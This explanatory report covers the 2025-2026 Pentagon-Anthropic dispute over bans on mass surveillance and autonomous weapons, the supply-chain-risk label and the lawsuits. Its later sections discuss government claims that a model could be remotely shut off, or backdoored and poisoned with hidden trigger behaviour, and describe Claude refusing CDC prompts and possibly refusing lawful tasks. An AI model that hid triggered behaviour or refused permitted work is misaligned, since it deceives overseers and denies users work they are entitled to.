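# The January 2026 deadlock between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military AI safeguards

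## What was the disagreement between the Pentagon and Anthropic?

The US Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic disagree over what the American military may do with Anthropic's AI model, Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the limits in its terms but insisted on keeping two: bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which systems select and attack human targets without a person deciding on each attack. The talks stalled in January 2026. In late February, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's products endanger national security systems. Anthropic sued in two courts, which have issued opposing rulings.

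Early accounts of the dispute, such as Reuters' *Exclusive-Pentagon clashes with Anthropic over military AI use, sources say*, relied on anonymous sources. The lawsuits have since established the main facts more firmly. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the talks, drawing on the two sides' emails and on declarations filed in the case. Many of those declarations came from Anthropic, but the government did not contest the facts that Lin took from them. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit disagrees with Lin about the law and has ruled for the government, but its April order traced the Pentagon's action to the same cause, Anthropic's refusal to authorize the two uses by contract.

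### The people, and the department's two names

Anthropic develops AI systems, including Claude, its main commercial product, and publishes research on their effects on society. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, campaigns publicly for AI safety. During the contract talks, he published a long essay that warned about AI in surveillance and autonomous weapons, among other things. The Pentagon came to resent his arguing in public about points he was negotiating in private.

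Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set the Pentagon's policy and, eventually, the deadline. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, handled the negotiations, trading emails and draft contract language with Amodei from December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026. Michael also wrote the four-page memorandum that the Pentagon used to justify calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It is dated March 2, two days before he emailed Amodei that he thought the two sides were "very close".

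Congress gave the Department of Defense its name in 1949. In September 2025 Trump signed an executive order that added "Department of War" as a secondary name and "Secretary of War" as a secondary title for Hegseth, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains. Both litigants use the newer name, so it appears in the titles of the lawsuits and in most of their statements.

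### What Claude is, and what a military does with it

Claude is a large language model. Engineers build such a model by running a program over an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside the model until it becomes good at predicting how text continues. They then train it further to follow instructions. The finished model can answer questions, condense documents, translate, or write software without programmers having written the answers in advance. This makes it useful, but it also means that nobody can list beforehand everything it will do, which matters a good deal in this dispute. The district court recorded as undisputed that models like Claude can produce responses that diverge from what their makers intended, or that carry over mistaken judgments from the training data.

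A model used as a chatbot answers a question and stops. With access to tools, such as a database, a web browser or a system for running code, it can act as an agent. The user sets a goal, and the model chooses a step, carries it out and uses the result to choose the next one, without waiting for new instructions. If an analyst wants to know where a certain ship has been, a chatbot could summarize one report about it. An agent could search the whole archive, pull out every sighting, plot the positions and mark the weeks with no data. It could also confuse two ships with similar names at the start and base all its later work on that error, with no one watching. Lin's order notes that the risks grow when a model works as an agent with little or no human supervision.

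Most of what a military wants from a language model is desk work. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, lists intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the ways the Pentagon and other national security agencies were already using Claude. The Pentagon has not published a full list. Intelligence analysis can mean picking out the few pages an officer needs to read from thousands, and planning can mean drafting several ways to move a unit and comparing how much fuel and time each would take. Cyber work includes looking for weak points in one's own network or an adversary's. Language models are also good at writing and repairing ordinary software, which armed forces need in large quantities.

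A model can also sort possible targets. It might read reports and image descriptions, pick out sites that look like ammunition depots, and rank them for an officer. This is still analysis, in a sense, but it is much closer to the use of force than summarizing is, and one of the two restrictions covers uses that are only slightly closer.

### The terms in dispute

A usage policy is the part of an agreement that states what a customer may and may not do with a model. Anthropic has one for the general public and had a looser one for the Pentagon. The looser policy bound the Pentagon only by contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

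The Pentagon wanted to replace Anthropic's list of limits with an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the customer use the model for any purpose the law permits. The version it proposed to Anthropic in fall 2025 would have covered the department, its contractors and its subcontractors. The main difference is that a ban written into a contract changes only if both parties agree, while the limits under an any-lawful-use clause change whenever the law does, even if the supplier objects.

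This is why the surveillance restriction mattered in practice. Mass surveillance means gathering or analyzing information about large numbers of people without a particular reason to suspect each of them. Amodei did not formally define the term in his February statement, but he gave an example. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless alone, but a capable AI system could automatically combine them into a picture of any person's life, and do this for a whole population. Amodei complained that some of this is legal today because the law has not caught up with the technology. If he is right about the law, an any-lawful-use clause would permit surveillance that he wanted to rule out.

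The contract banned *mass* surveillance of *Americans*, and Amodei said he supported lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work. Some coverage makes the restriction sound broader. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, for instance, describes a refusal to let Claude serve "domestic surveillance", with no mention of scale.

The weapons restriction depends on the difference between AI that advises a person about targets and AI that selects and attacks them. An advisory model might flag a building as a possible depot, but an officer checks the evidence, decides, and gives the order. A fully autonomous weapon, once switched on, finds its own targets and fires at them. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's internal policy on autonomy in weapons, classifies weapon systems by the human operator's role in selecting and attacking targets. People in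 the field describe this role as a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The table compares the directive's categories, as summarized by the Congressional Research Service, with advisory AI, which is not a weapon.

| Arrangement | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory AI | Proposes possible targets | Chooses the target and orders the attack |
| Semiautonomous weapon (human in the loop) | Engages the target | Selects the target or group of targets |
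| Human-supervised weapon (human on the loop) | Selects and engages targets | Monitors the weapon and can halt it |
| Autonomous weapon (human out of the loop) | Selects and engages targets | Activates it, then need not intervene |

Anthropic objected to the last row. Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely", and called partially autonomous ones, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defense of democracy. A model that produces a ranked list of sites for an officer is therefore permitted under Anthropic's position, as long as the officer actually makes the decision.

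That condition is harder to define than it looks in the table. An officer who approves two hundred machine-generated targets in an hour is formally in the loop but is not deciding much. Some of Reuters' sources said in January that Anthropic's representatives had raised concerns about Claude assisting weapons targeting "without sufficient human oversight", a broader concern than fully autonomous weapons. Human-supervised weapons are also hard to classify, because a person oversees them but doesn't decide on each attack.

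Anthropic also had different reasons for the two restrictions. It objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. Amodei wrote that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough", but he accepted that such weapons may one day prove critical to national defense. He treated mass domestic surveillance as wrong in itself because it is incompatible with democratic values, so making the model more accurate would not resolve that objection and might make the problem worse.

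### What Anthropic did not refuse

Anthropic was willing to work with the military. US defense and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. By January 2026, the usage policy for the Pentagon's work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, meaning attacks on other people's computer systems. Amodei said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make autonomous weapons more reliable, and that the department had not accepted. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

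The Pentagon's version of the policy had contained the two restrictions "at all times", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon set off the dispute by demanding their removal. It made that demand in fall 2025, according to the court record, some months before the January date that Fox News gives.

On the public evidence, the Pentagon and Anthropic were fighting over two uses of Claude that neither described as under way, spying on Americans and putting Claude in charge of weapons. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. The Congressional Research Service found no public sign, as of April 2026, that the department was using Claude or any comparable model within an autonomous weapon. But a statement of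 intent is weaker than a contract term, since the department can change its mind without asking anyone.

The dispute was largely over who gets to set the limit. When the D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the supply-chain label, Todd Blanche of the Justice Department wrote, in a post quoted by Fox News, that command over the armed forces and their operations rests with the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Amodei had already granted something very close to this in February, when he wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. They disagreed about whether declining to sell a product for a certain use is a military decision. Hegseth thought it was, and accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over operations. Anthropic thought it was stating what its product was fit for and what it was willing to supply.

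### Timeline

The later dates follow two case summaries, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* for the California suit and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* for the one in Washington, along with Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

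- **July 2025:** The Pentagon awards Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.
- **Fall 2025:** The Pentagon tells Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude.
- **January 9, 2026:** Hegseth orders an any-lawful-use clause into all Pentagon contracts for AI services.
- **January 29, 2026:** Reuters reports that the talks are at a standstill.
- **February 27, 2026:** Trump bans Anthropic's technology from federal agencies, and Hegseth announces the supply-chain label.
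- **March 4, 2026:** Anthropic receives the Pentagon's formal letter of designation.
- **March 9, 2026:** Anthropic sues in California and in Washington.
- **August 27, 2026:** Judge Lin rules for Anthropic in the California case.
- **September 25, 2026:** The D.C. Circuit rules for the government, 2–1, in the Washington case.
- **October 13, 2026:** Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case; the request is still pending on November 20.

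## What was the $200 million contract, and how was Claude already being used?

Most of the military's use of Claude came through Palantir, a data analytics company that sells software to the government, rather than through the $200 million contract. Defense and intelligence agencies had already been using Claude through Palantir for about eight months when Anthropic won the contract in July 2025. By early 2026, the Palantir version was running on classified networks and supporting military operations. According to Anthropic, it and the Pentagon were still working out what to build under the $200 million contract.

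### The July 2025 agreement

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025) states that the purpose was to develop "agentic AI workflows". The office wanted to use them for warfighting, intelligence and ordinary administration.

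Anthropic announced its award as a two-year agreement covering three kinds of work. Its staff would help the Pentagon find where AI could be most useful, then build prototypes trained further on the department's data. They would work with defense experts to anticipate how adversaries might misuse AI. The two sides would also share performance data and feedback.

The contract was legally a "prototype other transaction agreement". Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* explains that this is a binding instrument for funding research and prototypes, and that it is exempt from some of the regulations governing traditional contracts. The CDAO called the awards contracts, and the only difference that matters much here is that this kind of agreement leaves more of the terms to negotiation. It was not unusual at the time for suppliers to set their own limits on use. When OpenAI announced its parallel award,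 it wrote that all uses "must be consistent with OpenAI's usage policies and guidelines".

The $200 million was a ceiling, the most the Pentagon could pay under the agreement. The government is committed only to the sum it "obligates", or legally sets aside for the supplier. The Pentagon's award notice, *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), lists an obligation of $1,999,998 to Anthropic, about 1 percent of the ceiling. It lists the same amount for Google and for a company called AIQ Phase LLC, apparently the recipient of xAI's award, since the other three awards are accounted for. OpenAI had received its award a month earlier, and Breaking Defense (2025) reported an initial obligation of just under $2 million. The four awards had a combined ceiling of $800 million but initially committed the government to a little under $8 million.

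Nobody seems to have published what the Pentagon eventually paid Anthropic. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014* (2025), a contract database entry, still showed a total of $2.0 million in mid-August 2025, a month after the award. The Pentagon could have added money later, so this figure is only a documented minimum for its commitment.

The limited work described in Anthropic's court filing suggests that the final bill was well below the $200 million ceiling. *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which Anthropic filed that March, describes the agreement as the company's first direct one with the CDAO. Anthropic had agreed to help scope and develop possible uses and "eventually" to design a prototype. The only work the complaint says was done is scoping, though it adds that the Pentagon considered Claude the best solution for some of the proposals. *A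 Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), in The New York Times, reports instead that the Pentagon was using Anthropic's technology under the pilot program to analyze imagery and other intelligence data. Early trials on real data might explain both descriptions. But Anthropic knew the work first-hand and had little reason to understate it in a lawsuit where it wanted to show how useful it had been.

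Sources differ on the length of the agreement. The Pentagon's notice gave an estimated completion date of July 2026, after one year. The contract database lists an end date of July 14, 2027, which matches the two-year length given by Anthropic and the court. The earlier date may refer to an initial phase.

The $200 million ceiling, spread over two years, comes to $100 million a year. By Anthropic's own figures, its annual revenue rate was a little over $5 billion in August 2025 and $14 billion by February 2026. If the Pentagon had spent the full amount, the agreement would have brought in about 2 percent of revenue at the earlier rate and less than 1 percent at the later one. The Pentagon had committed only $2 million, about three and a half hours of revenue at the August rate. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also raised more than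 $60 billion from investors, half of it in February 2026.

Anthropic could therefore afford to lose the contract. The supply-chain label threatened much more revenue because it also affected what other companies could buy from Anthropic. The company gave the appeals court evidence of potential cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

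### The route through Palantir and Amazon

Claude reached classified networks separately, through a partnership that Anthropic and Palantir announced with Amazon Web Services (AWS) in November 2024 to offer Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies. Palantir built Claude into its AI Platform, software that lets an organization apply language models to its own data, and AWS supplied the cloud computing. The companies said officials could use the system to process large volumes of data, spot patterns, review documents and make decisions under time pressure. Judge Lin's March 2026 ruling, reproduced as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, dates the agencies' use of Claude from November 2024.

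Palantir hosted Claude in an environment accredited at Impact Level 6. *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI* explains that the Pentagon reserves this level for systems whose data needs the strongest protection, and that these systems can hold information classified up to "secret", one step below top secret. Palantir and AWS held the accreditation, and Anthropic depended on it to get Claude onto those networks. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, the versions built for national security work, through partner platforms.

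Under this arrangement, Anthropic supplied its model to a partner, and the partner supplied a product to the Pentagon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that it was the platform partners who had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic told the appeals court in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that the Pentagon's use was subject to that policy, with an addendum for government customers. Palantir's contracts with the Pentagon, which would show exactly how it passed the limits on, are not public.

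Many accounts merge the Palantir arrangement with the CDAO agreement. In March, for instance, Axios described a failed deal for the military to "continue licensing" Claude, as it had done for operations in Venezuela and Iran, which suggests there had been a single license. The New York Times guide treats them as separate. Another proposed agreement, to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal platform that gives staff access to commercial models, was never concluded.

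| Arrangement | Who dealt with whom | What the Pentagon received | Terms on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir and AWS, from November 2024 | Anthropic with its partners, and the partners with the Pentagon | Claude inside other companies' software, including on classified networks | Anthropic's policy with a government addendum, accepted by the partners |
| CDAO agreement, July 2025 | Anthropic with the Pentagon | Research meant to lead to prototypes | Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work |
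| GenAI.mil, under negotiation from fall 2025 | Anthropic with the Pentagon | Nothing, because the talks failed | In dispute |

The dispute began over deploying Claude on GenAI.mil. According to Anthropic's complaint, the Pentagon first asked for "all lawful uses" as a condition of that deployment, and later in 2025 it extended the demand to every existing and future deployment of Claude. This included the Palantir arrangement, where the Pentagon had been using Claude under the two restrictions without, as far as Anthropic knew, objecting to them.

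### What the security approvals meant

While those restrictions were in force, the government gave Anthropic several security approvals. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the Pentagon body that vets contractors, granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of checks. This clearance, which applies to a company rather than a product, allowed Anthropic to support classified projects. Anthropic said in its complaint that the government had also cleared its employees on those projects. Both kinds of clearance were still in place in March 2026, days after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

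In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole government, authorized Claude itself for FedRAMP High and for Impact Levels 4 and 5. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, is the government's system for checking the security of cloud products, and "High" is its most demanding level. On the Pentagon's own scale of Impact Levels, 4 and 5 cover controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive enough to need protection but is not secret.

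BigDATAwire's *Anthropic Joins Palantir’s FedStart Program to Deploy Claude Application* (2025) reported that in April 2025 Anthropic also joined a Palantir program that lets companies run their software inside Palantir's approved environment. Anthropic planned to offer the Claude application to government workers at FedRAMP High and Level 5. This was separate from the classified work, which required Level 6.

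These approvals are evidence about whether Anthropic could be trusted with government data. They do not establish that Claude's answers are reliable, let alone that it could safely run a weapon. But they are hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's later position, because its own vetters knew that Anthropic's contracts contained the two restrictions. Lin concluded that, before the dispute, the department had not regarded those restrictions as a sign of a security risk.

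In August 2025, Anthropic and the GSA announced a deal to make Claude available to all three branches of the federal government as part of a purchasing program called OneGov. The deal was a civilian counterpart to the military work, and the Pentagon's terms with Palantir did not depend on it.

### How much the Pentagon depended on Claude

Anthropic's complaint said that by early 2026 Claude was "reportedly" the Pentagon's most widely used frontier model (one of the most advanced available) and the only one on its classified systems. The complaint cited a February 18 New York Times article, so the claim is a newspaper report repeated by an interested party. Comments from Pentagon officials are consistent with it. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quotes an anonymous official who conceded that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly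 because rival companies "are just behind" in specialized government applications. The official also criticized Anthropic in the interview, which makes the concession more credible.

The best evidence that the Pentagon was relying on Claude in an active war while trying to replace it comes from a named official. In mid-March, after the designation, Cameron Stanley, who headed the CDAO, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

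Claude was difficult to replace partly because it was built into another company's product. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* reported that in late March the military was still using Claude mainly through Palantir's Maven Smart System, which brings imagery and other military data together so that commanders and analysts can work with it in one place. Switching models in such a system requires connecting the new model to the same data and tools, testing the results and getting the whole arrangement approved for classified work. In an interview quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026), Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, confirmed that the company's products were integrated with Claude and said he expected them to work with other models "in the future".

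Claude was still replaceable. The Pentagon already had contracts with three of Anthropic's competitors, and Hegseth reminded Amodei in February that it had many other vendors. It could do everyday work without Claude. DW reported, in an article on new Pentagon agreements with Anthropic's rivals that excluded the company, that more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel used GenAI.mil in the platform's first five months. The Pentagon depended on Claude mainly on classified networks, where the obstacle was the time needed to bring in a substitute.

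### What became of the contract

The GSA ended the OneGov deal first, on February 27, 2026, the day of Trump's ban. The Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic after it formally notified the company of the designation on March 4. Anthropic's April 22 brief lists the two-year, $200 million agreement among the canceled contracts but gives no cancellation date. The agreement lasted nine months at most.

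A final court victory for Anthropic would not automatically revive the contract. The company accepts that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, and it has not asked a judge in either of its lawsuits to make the department do business with it.

Canceling the CDAO agreement also did not affect the copies of Claude in Palantir's software, which Palantir supplied under its own arrangements. The Pentagon targeted those copies with the supply-chain risk designation, which barred its contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department. Anthropic argues that the Pentagon could have used ordinary procurement tools here too, such as negotiating with a prime contractor to drop a subcontractor.

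## What did Anthropic's safeguards block, and could they be enforced?

Anthropic limits the use of Claude by training the model to decline some requests, monitoring use for signs of harm, and requiring customers to agree to a usage policy. The two restrictions existed only in the usage policy. Once the Pentagon was running Claude on its own classified systems, Anthropic could neither see whether the department was following them nor enforce them. The government eventually shifted its argument to models that Anthropic had not yet delivered, over which the company has much more control.

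Much of the technical evidence comes from a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Ramasamy has an interest in the case, but the government submitted nothing in California to rebut the declaration and even relied on Ramasamy's description of the Pentagon's testing, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted.

| Safeguard | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
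|---|---|---|
| Training | Declines some requests, sometimes including work on classified material | Handles classified material |
| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see; cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | Anthropic's general policy | Fewer restrictions, but always the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans |

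### Training

After Claude has learned to predict text, Anthropic trains it further, partly to teach it what to refuse. The company has prevented Claude from performing tasks such as making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, according to the D.C. Circuit, which drew on Anthropic's own statements. Anthropic also trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a document setting out how it should behave. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the principles include respect for "individual privacy and political freedom".

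Training spreads Claude's tendencies across an enormous set of numbers, so it has no line of code blocking an action that a programmer could search for, as ordinary software does. The main practical way to find out what Claude will refuse is to give it requests and see how it responds.

Anthropic trained Claude Gov to refuse less in at least one area, work with classified documents. The commercial model may decline such work, which makes sense when a user might have stolen the document but doesn't help an intelligence analyst. Claude Gov can analyze documents marked "Top Secret", according to Lin's March ruling. It is less clear how much of Claude's constitution applies to Claude Gov, since Anthropic wrote the version it published in January 2026 for its general-access models. Emil Michael nevertheless attributed the Pentagon's problem with Anthropic to the constitution on CNBC in March,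 Parameter reported.

Training would be a poor way to enforce the two restrictions. Suppose an analyst asks Claude to summarize one person's movements from a file of phone locations. The request looks the same whether the Pentagon is investigating a single suspect or running the same prompt on every resident of a city. A model that labels a vehicle as a target may also be unable to tell whether an officer will check the label before a weapon fires. Anthropic could train Claude to turn down anything that looked like surveillance or targeting, but the model would then refuse much of the work Anthropic allowed.

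### Monitoring

Monitoring can catch some of what training misses. Anthropic monitors the commercial version of Claude for harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervenes. A company that can see thousands of requests from one customer may also notice a pattern that no single request reveals, so monitoring is the kind of safeguard most likely to detect mass surveillance.

Anthropic gave up most of its ability to enforce its safeguards on Claude Gov. A limited safeguard there records a risk score for each prompt, but Lin found that Anthropic cannot see the scores and that the safeguard cannot intervene or affect what the model does. The scores might help the Pentagon police its own staff. In its April brief, Anthropic told the appeals court that it also cannot operate or access any classifiers, programs that sort activity by type or risk, once Claude is supporting military operations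 through a partner's platform.

### The usage policy

Anthropic says it has never offered a model to any customer without a usage policy. It says the policy rules out uses Claude was not developed for or is not ready for.

Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers in stages. In June 2024 it introduced exceptions that let selected government agencies use Claude for legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence, but it kept its bans on designing or using weapons and on malicious cyber operations. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025 under a government addendum that removed some of the general restrictions. By January 2026, Anthropic was also letting agencies collect some intelligence and attack other people's computers.

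Anthropic's limits on surveillance also caused friction with civilian law enforcement. In September 2025 Semafor reported, citing unnamed officials, that Anthropic had turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies. Its limits on how the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could use Claude annoyed the White House. The Pentagon's addendum was a separate matter. Anthropic says the Pentagon first asked for "all lawful uses" that same month, but the timing alone does not show that one dispute led to the other.

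That episode is a fair example of how a usage policy works when customers respect it. The contractors asked first and Anthropic refused, so the company did not need to detect or block anything.

### The refusals at the CDC

Government lawyers in California repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which a general commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). This probably happened because the CDC has to ask about pathogens to study dangerous diseases, and some of its questions resembled those of a person trying to make a biological weapon.

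When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with the government and outside partners so that the CDC could use the model for its work. Ramasamy said the company acted promptly. The repair still took a while. An email from the contract talks, sent no earlier than December 4, 2025, described the issue as "now almost resolved". Lin found no sign that the CDC thought anyone had introduced the limits maliciously or even negligently, or that it was unhappy with how Anthropic handled them.

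The CDC was not using Claude Gov, so the incident is weak evidence about what the Pentagon would have encountered. But a government agency did find out during its work that Claude would not do something, and then depended on Anthropic for help. The D.C. Circuit wrote that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion".

### Why Anthropic could not enforce the two restrictions

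Anthropic's role in putting Claude on Pentagon systems is limited to supplying the model, either to the department or to a prime contractor. Outside cloud providers and the Pentagon then test it by giving it prompts that imitate the intended work and comparing its behavior with baseline results and human responses. Anthropic doesn't perform or supervise these tests, but it responds to the Pentagon's feedback. The Pentagon decides whether the model goes into service.

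After that, the model is a fixed set of numbers on computers that Anthropic does not control. The company cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Even to make a small change to how Claude behaves, Anthropic has to train a new model and offer it as a complete replacement, which has to pass the same tests.

If the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would therefore have had to hear about it from someone else, such as Palantir. It could then have responded as any supplier can to a broken contract, for example by complaining, suing or declining to supply the next model. An Anthropic executive once raised questions with a software vendor about how the military had used Claude in an operation. Michael later cited the episode against the company, but identified nothing that Anthropic did to stop the use.

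In his March memorandum, Michael called the restrictions an attempt by Anthropic to give itself an "operational veto". That description is fair only if the Pentagon honors its contracts, because it would then need Anthropic's agreement before using Claude for a banned purpose. Anthropic could not have stopped the Pentagon from ignoring the restrictions. Anthropic said it had proposed contract language disavowing any operational veto.

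The Pentagon evidently thought the restrictions mattered, because it fought hard to remove two terms that it could probably have broken without Anthropic noticing.

### The claims about shutdown, drift and backdoors

Michael's memorandum also claimed that Anthropic could interfere with Claude itself. The company might even disable the model, or change its behavior, in the middle of a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of the company's red lines, according to the memorandum. This fear would be reasonable for most commercial AI, because customers send their prompts to servers run by the supplier or its partners, and the supplier can close an account or swap the model at any time.

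The evidence suggests that Anthropic could not enforce its safeguards on the Pentagon's classified systems. In March, government lawyers argued that Anthropic could cut off access or push out harmful updates. Ramasamy replied under oath that Anthropic has no remote kill switch, that its staff cannot log into a Pentagon system during an operation, and that it could provide updates only with the government's approval. AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026), a repost of WIRED's reporting, describes the exchange.

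The government soon retreated in the California case. On March 17 Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he omitted that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. Government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern". Lin treated this as a concession that the original fear was unfounded.

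In the Washington case, Michael partly revived the claim with a declaration listing ways Anthropic could affect its models both before and after delivery. The declaration mentioned Anthropic engineers with security clearances. Anthropic answered that such engineers get access only if the Pentagon grants it, and then work under Pentagon oversight. Anthropic could therefore still gain access through these engineers, but the Pentagon can refuse it.

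The claim about "drift" was weaker still. Michael used the term to mean that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, but a deployed model does not absorb new training data or change on its own. It can go out of date. For example, a model trained before an adversary fields a new missile will have no information about that missile unless someone supplies it. This gives the Pentagon a reason to want newer models from Anthropic, yet the memorandum raised concerns about receiving them.

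"Backdoor" is harder to assess because the word has two meanings, and the memorandum did not explain how either kind would work. In ordinary computing, a backdoor is a hidden way into a running system. Ramasamy's declaration denies that Anthropic has one, and the government produced no evidence of one. In AI research, a backdoor can also be a hidden behavior trained into a model that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. For example, a model could work perfectly for months and then give false answers whenever a certain place name came up. Anthropic's lack of access after delivery would not prevent this, because the model needs no connection to its maker to behave this way.

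### Could Anthropic sabotage the next model?

The risk of a hidden behavior of this sort became the government's main technical argument. Its lawyers called the threat "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might secretly alter a new version of Claude before delivering it. Michael had already warned in his memorandum that such a change would be hard to detect because the technology is opaque.

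This point is technically serious because Anthropic openly trains values into Claude, and nobody can determine everything the finished model will do by inspecting it. The Pentagon's tests would probably catch a model that refused to help plan an attack, but they might well miss behavior triggered by a prompt that no tester thought to try.

There is much less evidence that Anthropic would poison a model. The Pentagon mentioned an audit of its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but it never claimed to have found any, and it submitted no evidence that its tests were inadequate. It also controls when a new model goes into service, so it could keep the old one while it investigated. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. OpenAI, Google or xAI could poison a model in the same way.

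The government said Anthropic was different because the Pentagon no longer trusted it. Lin did not think this was enough to justify the supply-chain label. At a hearing in May, two of the three appeals judges suggested that it might be, given how unpredictable AI tools are, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The court ruled for the Pentagon in September.

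Anthropic had a good reply to the accusation of sabotage. It argued that a company that wanted to harm the military would have quietly signed the Pentagon's terms and stayed in the supply chain. It added that the any-lawful-use clause would not have reduced the danger, because a saboteur could sign that too.

The reply works less well against a milder worry. Without meaning harm, Anthropic might train the next Claude to reflect its own views about surveillance or weapons a little more strongly, and an analyst might discover this only when the model refused a lawful task. The CDC's experience makes this easier to imagine than a plot. But this is a reliability problem, which the Pentagon could reduce by testing the model and keeping a second supplier.

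### Why the Pentagon might still have needed Anthropic's staff

Reuters' January report seems to conflict with Anthropic's claim that it had no control over Claude after delivery. Some of Reuters' anonymous sources said the Pentagon would probably need Anthropic's cooperation, because the company had trained its models to avoid steps that might lead to harm and its staff would be the ones to retool them.

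The two accounts are compatible. Anthropic cannot access a model it has already delivered, but it trains the new ones. The Pentagon could have used its existing copies of Claude for a purpose the contract banned, unless the model refused. In that case, changing the contract would not have helped, and the Pentagon would have needed Anthropic to train a different version.

An any-lawful-use clause would therefore have permitted the Pentagon to try any legal use of Claude, without guaranteeing that Claude would do the work. Anthropic's technical leverage was that it could decline to build what the Pentagon wanted. That leverage would work slowly, because the department would still have a working copy of Claude, which would fall a little further behind its competitors with each new release.

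## Why did the Pentagon demand "any lawful use"?

The Pentagon's leaders wanted to decide for themselves, within the law, how the military uses AI. Emil Michael traces the demand to August 2025, when he took over the department's AI portfolio and read its existing contracts. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that he found "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do", including planning missile and bomb strikes. He set out to renegotiate with every model supplier, and in January 2026 Hegseth made that negotiating position a department-wide order.

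### The January 9 memorandum

Hegseth's six-page memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), is mostly about adopting AI quickly. He told the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and launched seven flagship projects, including drone swarms and GenAI.mil. He addressed suppliers' limits near the end, in a paragraph on what "responsible AI" should mean, writing that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into any department contract for AI services.

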